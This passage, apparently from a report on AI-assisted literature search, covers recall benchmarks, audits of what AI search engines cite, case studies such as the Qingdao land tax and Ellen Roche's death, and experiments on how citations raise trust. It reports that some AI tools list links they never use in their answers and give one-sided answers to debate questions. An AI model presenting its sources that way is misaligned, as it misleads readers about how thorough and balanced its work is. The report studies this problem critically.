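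*TaxoBench* allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same surveys in both rounds of testing. When Zhang and colleagues tested three newer agents in 2026, the best recall rose from 20.9% to 25.1%. The later test described each topic more neutrally, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. The newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, and their precision fell.

A model can improve overall without getting better at searching the literature. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* tested three modes of GPT-5 on a narrow preliminary search in PubMed, where human reviewers had found eight relevant systematic reviews. Each mode found two of the eight. None invented references, a common failure a few years earlier.

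The Spanish plume test used models from mid-2026, and newer ones are already available. The newer models may write better queries and judge passing mentions more accurately, but scanned images and blocked websites will still hinder them.

Random variation between runs also makes progress hard to measure. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four widely available tools with a librarian's list over sixteen runs. Prompts in ordinary language often returned too few papers, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's list. Prompts with AND and OR produced more records that a person could verify, but repeated runs still gave different sets of papers. The Spanish plume team ran each tool only once per task, so a difference of a few articles between this year's model and next year's could easily be due to chance.

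## Records of what AI search and AI-assisted papers cite

Most people use AI to answer a question or help write a paper, rather than to repeat a systematic review, and researchers can count the links and references that result. In these records, AI search engines cite many sites that don't appear on Google's first page, although a large share of their citations still goes to a few big sites. Authors who use language models have been citing slightly newer and less famous work than before, but the models may not be the reason.

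### Sites beyond Google's first page

An AI search engine finds web pages and writes an answer with links to some of them. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five such systems with Google's ordinary results on 4,706 English queries. One was AI Overviews, the summary that Google shows above those results. On average, 53% of the sites in an Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

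A site can miss the top ten for one question and still be popular, so these figures don't show that the Overviews cited obscure sources. Traffic rankings are a better guide. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited on the web, compared with 81% to 86% for the five AI systems. The AI systems did cite less popular sites more often, but the gap is much smaller than 53% suggests. On average, their answers mentioned between 71% and 78% of the main ideas that the team identified for each query, no more than the 78% mentioned in the titles and snippets of Google's ten results.

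Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about popularity in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Google's AI answers linked to the 1,000 most visited sites significantly more often than its ordinary results did, and to smaller sites significantly less often. But with that many results, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

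Different queries or dates might explain the disagreement, but different products can't, because both teams studied AI Overviews. The date might matter because Overviews change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, the pages cited in Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary results.

A single AI answer usually has fewer links than a page of search results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to Google and Bing. The AI answers averaged 4.3 links, compared with 10.3 for the Google and Bing results pages. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers.

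Of all the sites in that audit, 37% appeared only in AI answers, a quarter only in Google or Bing, and 38% in both. But the audit compared six AI engines with two search engines, and Microsoft's Copilot supplied almost half of the AI citations. Someone who uses one AI engine gets much less of this variety.

### Thousands of small sites and a few large ones

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 7,675 different sites, 59% of them only once, but the 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations.

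Both figures can be true because one counts sites and the other counts citations. The engines made roughly 27,000 citations, so the top 25 sites received about 6,500, an average of 260 each. Some 4,500 sites received one each, about 17% of the total. A randomly chosen citation is therefore more likely to point to one of the top 25 sites than to one of the 4,500 sites cited only once, even taken together.

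The small sites are also spread across all 712 questions, so a person who asks about one vaccine sees the few relevant to it, along with the same big sites as everyone else.

Not all the small sites deserve more readers. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16% of the pages it could check. About 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the top 25 sites. Government sites, which are useful for a literature review, received a third of the top 25's citations. That is encouraging for agency reports, at least those from well-known American agencies.

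Zhang and colleagues found that citations were less concentrated in AI answers than in Google or Bing, measured by the Gini index of inequality. This result is weaker than it looks, because an engine that makes few citations will cite most of its sites only once and so tend to score low whatever its preferences. The team suspects that low citation counts partly explain the scores of Gemini and Grok.

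Prominent people can have the same advantage as prominent sites. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (2026) audited AI answers about Web3, a group of blockchain-based online services. It found a form of cumulative advantage, in which creators already in the top ten for attention received more exposure in the citations than chance would predict.

### The search company's own sites

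For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to six Chinese and four American AI engines in March 2026. The 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek, the least concentrated engine, and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin, the most concentrated.

Three of the Chinese engines cited their own companies' sites far more often than other engines did. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other engines. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance sites, more than 13 times their share elsewhere, and Tencent's Yuanbao gave 14.2% to Tencent sites, about six times their share elsewhere. This may not be deliberate, since a company can probably search its own pages more easily than its rivals can, but the effect on readers is the same.

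The evidence on Google is weaker. *User First Intelligence* (2026), which uses data from the marketing software company Ahrefs, lists YouTube and Google's site among the most cited domains in Google's AI products. But for questions about information technology, ChatGPT also cited Google's site more than any other outside the companies concerned, so the popularity of Google's sites could explain much of why Google's AI products cite them.

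### Forum posts and older pages

AI search engines differ a lot in how often they cite informal sources. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through Google and a small OpenAI model with web search. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of Google's ordinary results and 8.5% of the links in its AI Overviews, but only 0.1% of the OpenAI model's citations. Government and institutional sites accounted for roughly 7% to 9% of the sources in each.

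Even when the AI summaries cited social media, they used less of its content than of other sources. The figures suggest that being on the open web isn't enough to get a post cited. But most of the social media posts came from general sites such as Reddit, Quora and Facebook, so the figures don't show how an engine would treat a research forum.

AI search engines may also favour newer pages. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with Google on questions about consumer products. The typical page they cited about cars was between 148 and 217 days old, compared with 493 days for Google's results. The team could date only 43% to 73% of the pages about cars, depending on the engine. Newer pages help someone buying a car, but the same preference would make a 1994 evaluation of school meals harder to find.

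### Languages in the citations

About half of the 120 questions in the ten-engine audit were in Chinese and half in English. Liu and colleagues recorded the language of the cited sites' titles:

| Engine | Sites with Chinese titles | Sites with English titles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.0% | 75.8% |
| Google AI | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| Grok | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Perplexity | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek | 45.7% | 54.2% |
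| Kimi | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| Doubao | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Yuanbao | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Wenxin | 93.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen | 96.3% | 3.7% |

ChatGPT and Qwen users are therefore searching largely separate literatures. ChatGPT may have answered many of the Chinese questions from English sites, or cited a wider range of sites when the question was in English. The table counts each site once, however often an engine cited it, so it doesn't show which happened.

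All other languages together made up less than 1.2% of the sites on each engine. None of the questions were in those languages, so the low share is unsurprising and gives little indication of whether the engines would cite a Portuguese report on *merenda escolar* (school meals).

### One-sided answers and unused links

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested AI search and deep research tools in August 2025. They counted the links that each tool listed but never cited in its text. For 168 debate questions, they also counted an answer as one-sided if it made no statement for one of the sides. The table shows the results for the deep research modes.

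| Tool | Links listed per answer | Links never cited in the text | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 0% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 94.8% |

You.com's standard deep research mode listed about 57 links but cited about 19 of them, so a reader who judged the search by the length of the list would overestimate what went into the answer. GPT-5 cited every link it listed, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were still one-sided.

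The test is lenient in that an answer with 30 statements for one side and one for the other would pass. But the questions were leading. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a tool that answers the question as worded will list reasons why it can't. GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, which suggests that it was following the wording. A neutral question might well get a more balanced answer.

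Unused links are common in Chinese engines too. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied four of them and found that nearly 40% of the cited sources never appeared in the body of the answer.

Ordinary search results make disagreement easier to notice. Kirsten and colleagues also tested questions with a yes, no or mixed answer. Google's top ten results all took the same position on only 16% of them, while the AI engines gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. When the team asked again five minutes later, with the engines' randomness set as low as possible, 9% to 27% of the answers changed position, depending on the engine.

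### The earlier dispute over online journals

Researchers had a similar argument when journals moved online. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), James Evans used a database of 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues became available online, authors cited more recent work and concentrated their citations on fewer journals and articles. He suggested that people leafing through printed volumes came across work they weren't looking for, whereas online searches and links led them quickly to the prevailing opinion.

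Larivière, Gingras and Archambault replied in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009). They measured what share of papers were cited, and how many papers it took to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of all citations. These measures all showed that citations were spreading over more papers.

Both findings could be right. Evans linked citations to how much of each journal was online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend, which has many other causes. If longer reference lists were spreading citations out, for example, online access could have slowed the spread without reversing it. We can't tell from the overall trend what would have happened without online journals. Evans's comparison gives better evidence of this, but other changes in the same journals could have affected his result.

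### What authors cite after adopting language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in reading and citing. To measure reading, they used 246 million views and downloads on arXiv. Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in February 2023, so they compared the change among visitors arriving from Bing with the change among those from Google.

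To study citing, the researchers used preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover much of science and social science. They used a program to check the abstracts for signs of AI writing, and treated the date of an author's first flagged paper as the date that author adopted a language model. They then compared each author's references before and after that date with those of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

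| | Visitors from Bing after the chat launched | Authors after adopting a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% more visits | 11.9% more likely to cite them |
| Typical age of the work | 0.18 years younger | 0.38 years younger |
| Earlier citations to the work | Fewer | 2.3% lower |

All three changes are small, and they run counter to the fear that AI would promote old and famous papers. The references became about four and a half months younger, and younger papers have had less time to collect citations, so age alone may explain the 2.3% drop. The increase in citations to books was not statistically significant on SSRN.

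These results seem to conflict with *Citing Less Critically*, in which Liu and colleagues had models fill in missing citations and got references up to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human ones. But nobody checked or edited the models' citations in that experiment, whereas an author can ignore a model's suggestions or use the model only to improve the English. The experiment also dropped between 18% and 60% of each model's references because they matched no record. If the real papers among them were mostly obscure, dropping them would make the models' references look more highly cited than they were.

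The models also cited people further from the authors in a network of co-authors, on average 3.65 to 3.89 steps away, compared with 3.4 steps for the human citations.

### Whether research topics are narrowing

The range of topics that researchers study could shrink even if their reference lists become more varied. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. They measured engagement by how often papers that cite the same work also cite one another.

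In that study, however, AI mostly means machine learning used as a research method, and many of the papers predate chatbots. Such methods need a lot of data, so they could draw researchers towards topics where data are plentiful, which would narrow science even if nobody used AI to search the literature.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found less change. It analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured topic diversity by how little the vocabulary of two papers overlaps, averaged over many pairs. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

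In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall faster after 2022. Much of that fall came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles, which more journals now require. Removing 105 such phrases largely eliminated it. Without this check, researchers could easily have attributed the fall to language models.

The measure might also miss a real narrowing, because two random papers share so little vocabulary that the average stays close to its maximum. The number of references per paper kept growing, and the growth seems to have accelerated in the health and life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues think AI help with literature reviews may be one reason. But a longer list isn't necessarily more varied, since an author could fill it with more of the same well-known papers.

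### The tool or the people who adopt it

Suppose curious authors take 30% of their references from little-known papers and other authors take 20%, whatever tools they use. If 70% of the authors who adopt AI are curious, compared with 30% of those who don't, adopters will average 27% and non-adopters 23%. A comparison of the two groups would show a difference of four percentage points that looks like an effect of AI, even though using AI didn't change what anyone cited.

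Kusumegi and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing authors with their own earlier work, which controls for any trait that stays the same. It doesn't control for other changes that happen at about the time an author adopts a language model. An author who moves into a new field might start using a model to learn the vocabulary, and would cite newer papers because the field is young. A new co-author could bring both the model and a different set of references.

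The program that detects AI writing can flag an author who used a model to polish an abstract but found every reference by hand, and it can miss one who used AI to search but wrote the text without it. The comparison is therefore better evidence about writing with AI than about searching with it.

The launch of Bing's chat is closer to an experiment because Microsoft, not the readers, chose the date. But the launch could also have changed who used Bing. If people interested in new technology switched from Google that month, and already preferred newer papers, the average age of the papers would have fallen even if the chat had no effect. Many visitors from Bing probably never used the chat, which would make any effect look smaller. Kusumegi and colleagues say that their study doesn't identify causes.

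Audits of search engines avoid this problem because researchers send the same queries to every engine. But they record only what an engine cites, not what anyone reads. A Pew Research Center study, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

Random assignment would separate the tool's effect from the traits of the people who choose to use it. A university could offer an AI search tool to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who ask for it, then compare the references in the papers that the two halves later write. Curious authors and people changing fields would be about equally common in each half, so a clear difference between the halves' references would be good evidence that the tool caused it.

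## Case reports and experiments on the appearance of thoroughness

Citations make people trust an AI answer more, even when the citations have nothing to do with the answer. A report can therefore gain trust by looking well researched, even if its search missed sources. In a few cases, somebody later traced the missing sources, so we can compare how thorough the search looked with what it missed. One of these searches preceded the death of a volunteer in a medical experiment. In another case, an AI model found published proofs that the people behind a specialist website had overlooked.

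### Land taxes in German Qingdao

Germany ruled the Chinese port of Qingdao from 1898 to 1914. It taxed land there at 6% of its value each year but did not tax buildings. The colony interests followers of Henry George, the 19th-century American economist who wanted to replace all taxes with a single tax on land. In the common English-language account, *Land Reform in Kiaochow, China* (1984), Silagi credits George with inspiring the tax law and concludes that the colony had largely put his single tax into practice.

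In 2025 Lars Doucet, a policy analyst who writes about land taxes, asked several versions of ChatGPT about the colony. The earlier versions repeated the English-language account and missed the German sources. Deep Research wrote a much longer report than the quick answer, but Doucet scored it no higher. GPT-5 Thinking later answered correctly and cited a German primary source.

Doucet had worked through the German material himself. His article *The curious case of Qingdao, China's land value tax* (2025) draws on a 1914 book by Wilhelm Schrameier, the official who designed the taxes, and on the work of Wilhelm Matzat, who was born in Qingdao and published long-lost documents from the colony.

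According to Schrameier's figures, the land tax was the main source of revenue in the early years. But from 1905 the colony also received a share of the tariffs collected by the Chinese customs office, and this share soon became its largest source of income. Matzat also found Schrameier's first draft of the tax rules. It doesn't mention George, and it includes a tax on trade, which goes against George's ideas. Matzat concluded that Schrameier had arrived at policies similar to George's for practical reasons.

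Silagi's account is right that the colony never had an income tax and that its land tax was high. But someone who read only Silagi wouldn't learn that tariffs later overtook the land tax, or that Matzat disputes George's influence. A longer report based on the same account has the same gaps, and its length makes readers less likely to suspect them.

Doucet's article appeared between the earlier tests and this one, so GPT-5 Thinking's better answer isn't necessarily a sign of progress. The article explained the German findings in English, translated key passages and named the originals, one of which is free on the Internet Archive. A model with web search could have found on one English page what the earlier models would have had to piece together from German texts. The German citation doesn't rule this out, because the model could have found that source through the article.

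Doucet could have separated the two explanations by blocking GPT-5's access to the article, or by giving an older model the same question after the article came out. A question about another colony with good German sources and no English summary would also have been a fairer test. Even a clean comparison would have covered only one question, marked by one person.

The article's existence didn't guarantee that AI tools would use it. Progress.org, a website about George's ideas, lists it on the contributor page *Lars Doucet*. According to the page *Progress LLM*, an AI research assistant drafts the site's encyclopedia from a curated index of sources, under human editorial review. The entry *Tsingtao (Kiautschou) Land Tax* (2026) was added in July 2026, a year after Doucet's article. It describes the colony as the only state-like territory to adopt "a full single tax on land" and doesn't mention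 tariffs.

Of the entry's six footnote marks, five lead to Silagi and one to an English-language book from 1983. The entry does report that Schrameier sometimes denied George's influence, though in 1912 he called the colony "an exact realization of Henry George's principles". Doucet's article may not have been in the index, in which case the assistant could not have used it. The footnotes, exact page numbers and promise of human review give a reader little reason to suspect that nearly everything comes from one article.

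### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered in 2001 for an experiment at Johns Hopkins University on how healthy lungs protect themselves against asthma attacks. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that doctors had used against high blood pressure in the 1950s. She began to cough the next day, her lungs and then other organs failed, and she died on 2 June.

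The principal investigator, Alkis Togias, had cited four studies in which 20 people inhaled hexamethonium with no reported harm. He had searched PubMed and consulted current textbooks. Between 1953 and 1962, journals had published a series of reports linking the drug to lung damage, but his application to the hospital's ethics committee included none of them. The committee did not look for more evidence. Hopkins officials said it had relied on information from a researcher it knew to be experienced.

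The federal Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that both the researchers and the committee had failed to obtain literature on a known association between the drug and lung damage. It said this evidence was "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches" and also appeared in recent textbooks on lung pathology.

Some of the evidence was much harder to find than that. McLellan (2001) reported in *1966 and all that*, published in *The Lancet*, that MEDLINE began in the mid-1960s. Records from about 1958 to 1965 were in a separate database, OLDMEDLINE, which many researchers may not have known about. These records had no abstracts and few subject headings, which didn't match current ones. Quint (2001) wrote in *The Blame Game* that a searcher needed to know the heading "Methonium Compounds" to find the earliest papers.

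| Evidence | Where it was in 2001 | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from 1953 to 1957 | Printed journals, too old for either database | Printed indexes, or the reference lists of later papers |
| Reports from 1958 to 1962 | The period covered by OLDMEDLINE | A separate search using an old subject heading |
| A review article from 1972 | A journal from the period MEDLINE covered | An ordinary database search, if MEDLINE held the article |
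| Recent textbooks on lung pathology | Libraries | Looking beyond textbooks of lung medicine |
| A French website listing the old studies | The open web | A search on Yahoo or Google |
| Two illnesses in a 1978 study | Unpublished | Asking the researchers who ran it |

The website is the clearest missed opportunity. *Re: Internet* (Stimpert, 2001), a post to an archivists' mailing list, quotes a *Baltimore Sun* report on the findings of Hopkins's own committee of inquiry. According to the report, the committee accepted that a routine web search would have found the site. Togias found a website linking the drug to lung damage only after Roche was in hospital. That website was Pneumotox, a catalogue of drugs that damage the lungs, and it was probably the one the committee meant. Pneumotox's current page, *Hexamethonium*, lists two papers, from 1959 and 1962.

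Quint adds that medical librarians quickly found relevant papers when they searched the databases Togias had used and some others. But the librarians already knew there was something to find, which makes it much easier to choose the right terms and keep looking.

Togias's main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche's death, the university disclosed that two volunteers in that study had fallen ill, one of them seriously, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*. The researchers had not thought the drug was to blame and had not reported the illnesses, so no literature search could have uncovered them. Togias's lawyer said the Hopkins study would probably not have gone ahead if the researchers had reported a serious illness. That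 is plausible, but the lawyer also had an interest in defending Togias.

The four studies would have been weak evidence of safety even if nobody in them had fallen ill. If a drug harms one person in ten, the chance that 20 people in a row escape harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The short list of references looked adequate because it contained studies of exactly the right procedure, but those studies were too small to reveal a moderately common danger reliably.

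The inquiries into Roche's death don't support blaming it simply on a poor literature search, as Quint's editorial does in its opening. Neither the internal nor the external review panel thought the older reports would have stopped the experiment. Those reports mainly concerned patients who had taken the drug for long periods to treat high blood pressure, which is very different from inhaling it in an experiment.

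The federal office also listed many failures unrelated to searching. The first volunteer had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers gave the drug to others before those symptoms cleared and before telling the committee about them. The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not warn of possible lung damage. The committee had not reviewed the study at a full meeting.

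A better search might still have helped. If the researchers had found the old reports, they could have warned volunteers about the risk, and they would have had a reason to take the first volunteer's cough more seriously. Togias had put the cough down to a viral infection.

Accounts of the case contain errors and contradict one another. Stimpert was correcting another subscriber, who believed the researchers had searched Yahoo and Google before going ahead. The *Sun* reported that PubMed went back to about 1960, but Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* gives 1966. The date matters because an index that began in 1960 could have included the 1962 paper. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* calls Roche the fourth person to receive the drug, but she was the third according to the federal letter.

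### Overlooked solutions to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that catalogues them and marks which are still open. In October 2025, users of GPT-5 discovered that problem 339, which the site listed as open, had been solved about 20 years earlier.

The mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney then ran thousands of GPT-5 queries on problems in the catalogue. They reported finding published solutions to ten problems that the website listed as open, and significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president at the time, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a paper containing a solution.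 Weil deleted his post.

GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems, but had not solved any itself. Such papers are hard to find because they can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording. Other mathematicians could correct Bloom's catalogue, yet these solutions were still missing from it.

The task suited an AI tool better than a literature review would. Each question was narrow, a single paper could answer it, and a mathematician could check the answer by reading the proof. False leads wasted some time but did little harm. Answering Doucet's question required several sources that disagreed with one another, and the first plausible account contained no sign that other accounts existed.

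Nobody knows how complete the Erdős search was. Some of the problems still listed as open on the website may have had published solutions that GPT-5 missed. The ten successes are good evidence that AI search can find papers that specialists have overlooked, but they don't show what share of the published solutions it found.

### Readers and repeated sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested whether people notice when several reports depend on one source. Participants read accounts that agreed on a conclusion and relied either on different primary sources ("true consensus") or all on the same one ("false consensus"). Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way.

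By the earlier arithmetic for repeated sources, participants should have been much less confident when every account relied on the same source. Yet many treated the two kinds of consensus alike right after saying that a true consensus was more believable.

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found a less discouraging pattern in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. They suspected that people in the original experiments had doubted whether the supposedly independent sources were independent, since several economists, for example, can work from the same official statistics. The illusion appeared again when the sources' independence was ambiguous, but when the researchers made it clear that the sources were independent, participants generally gave more weight to the true consensus.

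Together, these experiments suggest that people can discount repetition if somebody points out where the evidence came from, which a reference list doesn't do. In the encyclopedia entry on Qingdao, readers can at least see from the repeated footnote number that five marks lead to the same article. If the marks had led to five articles that all relied on Silagi, readers would have had to open each one to find out. Readers of Greenberg's muscle disease papers faced that problem, and the experiments don't suggest that many people would check unprompted.

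Both sets of experiments used short texts prepared for the purpose. A specialist who knows which laboratories share data might do better than the participants, but a newcomer reading an AI report probably would not, and would have more claims to check.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let participants ask a commercial chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant or random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

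Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant ones, but the researchers didn't assign people to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so. Some of the difference in trust could therefore have existed before they clicked. This problem doesn't affect the result for showing citations, because the researchers decided which answers had them.

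Li and Aral (2025) tested a similar question on a much larger scale in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Reference links significantly raised trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented. Participants who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the smaller experiment, where trust and checking went in opposite directions.

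On average, however, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search. Citations raised trust from this lower starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that people believe whatever an AI tool produces. Some scepticism would also be sensible, because links often fail to support the text beside them.

Li and Aral also tried highlighting how certain the AI was of its statements. This lowered trust whether the stated confidence was high or low. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has a reason to add links and hide uncertainty. An honest note such as "this search probably missed half the relevant studies" might also lower trust, although the experiment tested confidence in the answer, not estimates of what the search had missed.

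Trusting an answer more because it has citations is reasonable in itself. Sources make a writer's errors easier to catch, and people who invent references risk being found out. But citations are no longer a useful sign of reliability when a tool can add links with almost no effort and few readers open them. The DeepTRACE audit found that some tools even list links they never use in the text.

### The illusion of exploratory breadth

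In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They divide the proposed uses of AI in science into four roles. An "Oracle" searches and summarises literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" stands in for data that are hard to collect, a "Quant" analyses data, and an "Arbiter" judges papers and proposals.

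One danger they describe is an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose psychologists start using language models in place of human participants. Questions that a model can answer in text become cheap to study, while questions about touch or movement still need people in a laboratory. If most of the field made this switch, research on touch and movement could dwindle without anybody deciding to abandon it.

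The same reasoning extends to literature reviews, with sources in place of hypotheses. A researcher may believe that a search has covered a subject when it has covered only the part the tool could reach. This is an illusion only if the search is narrower than it appears and the researcher overestimates its coverage.

The evidence for the first condition is strong, at least for many tools and subjects. Doucet's Deep Research report is a small example, and the comparisons with finished reviews are much better evidence. The evidence for the second condition is indirect. Yousif and colleagues measured confidence in a conclusion, and the separate studies by Ding and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured trust in an answer. None of them asked how much of the relevant literature people thought they had seen, and a reader could trust every sentence of a report while assuming that it covers only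 a small part of the subject.

The participants also differ from the researchers Messeri and Crockett worry about, who have more training in judging evidence than the general public and can ask colleagues what a search has missed. Asking colleagues helps less if they use the same tools. The Hopkins ethics committee, whose members largely had medical or scientific training, still accepted a short list of studies from someone with a good reputation. That case involved no AI, so AI may worsen a weakness that already existed.

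In the Erdős case, the AI search widened the known literature, which is the opposite of what Messeri and Crockett fear. But the person who then announced the results assumed that problems listed as open on one website had not been solved by anyone. That human mistake is very close to the illusion Messeri and Crockett describe.

A direct test would give readers reports with known recall. Researchers could keep the text the same, vary the number of references and the amount of search activity shown, and ask readers to estimate what share of the relevant literature the search had found. If a counter reading "1,200 papers screened" raised those estimates while actual recall stayed at 40%, the appearance of thoroughness would be misleading readers about coverage, not just making them trust the answer.

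## Tests of ways to estimate and reduce what is missing

An author can estimate how many relevant papers a search missed, but the usual estimates tend to be too low. In the Spanish plume test, comparing the lists from the two best tools would have given an estimate of at most 67 articles, when there were 102. Studies have measured gains from some remedies, such as searching a second index, but people often recommend others, such as asking a tool for opposing evidence, without testing them.

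### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this method, called capture-recapture, to literature searches. Suppose one search finds a relevant papers, another finds b, and m papers are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first should find the same share of the second's papers as of all N papers that exist:

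m/b = a/N, so N = ab/m

If two searches find 60 and 50 papers on school meals, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together they find 80, so about 20 are missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, tried this on a single journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They looked for randomised trials by searching MEDLINE and going through the journal by hand. The formula gave an estimated total of 160 trials, about two of which both searches had missed (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). Capture-recapture suited this case because the two searches missed trials for different reasons. MEDLINE had indexed some trials badly, and the hand searchers had overlooked others.

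Different AI tools often fail for the same reasons. Codex found 42 of the Spanish plume articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research must both have found at least 42 + 40 − 57 = 25 of the same articles. The estimated total is therefore at most 42 × 40 ÷ 25, or about 67. Webster and Kemp's more exact formula raises this to about 70, with a standard deviation of about 6, so chance alone can't explain the gap between the estimate and 102.

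Suppose, for example, that 100 papers exist, and each of two tools has an 80% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. On average, each tool finds 45 papers, and about 32.5 of these are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 62 papers, of which the tools have found 57 or 58. This suggests that they missed about five papers, when they actually missed more than 40. If tools face the same paywalls and scanned pages, the overlap in their results can therefore make a search look more complete than it is.

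With a library login, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Their results must have had between 59 and 79 articles in common, so the estimated total would be between 82 and 110, a range that includes the true figure.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. A search in English and another in Portuguese might have almost no sources in common, which would produce an enormous estimate even if each search had found nearly everything in its own language.

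Medical reviewers have mostly compared databases. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) estimated that four databases supplied 68% of the potential articles at the first screening and 81% at the full-text stage. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews in surgery* estimates that 93% of eligible articles were found. Databases index many of the same journals, so the true shares are probably lower.

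### Sampling outside the search

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, tested more directly what its keyword search had missed. The search could miss papers that didn't name a model in the title or abstract, so the team checked a sample of the 132,899 OpenAlex records it had not returned on two related topics. Based on the sample, the team estimated that these records included about 4,761 more eligible papers. The search had found 7,138 on the same topics in the same period, or about 60% of the estimated total.

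This method doesn't require two independent searches, but it only estimates what was missed within the chosen pool. It doesn't count papers that are outside OpenAlex or filed under other topics. Recovering the missing papers would also be slow, because someone would have to read about 28 records to find each eligible one.

The sample also suggests that the loss was close to random on the features the team compared. The missing papers differed significantly from the others only in that more of them named ChatGPT and fewer named GPT-4.

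### When to stop screening

When a broad search returns more records than a reviewer wants to read, a random sample of the unread ones can help estimate how many relevant papers remain. Suppose 10,000 records are unread and a sample of 300 contains none that are relevant. If 1% of the unread records were relevant, the chance of drawing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the relevant share is therefore about 1%, or 100 papers. If the reviewer had already found 50 relevant papers, those could be only a third of the relevant papers in the search results. Lowering the bound to ten papers would take a sample of about 2,600, again with none relevant.

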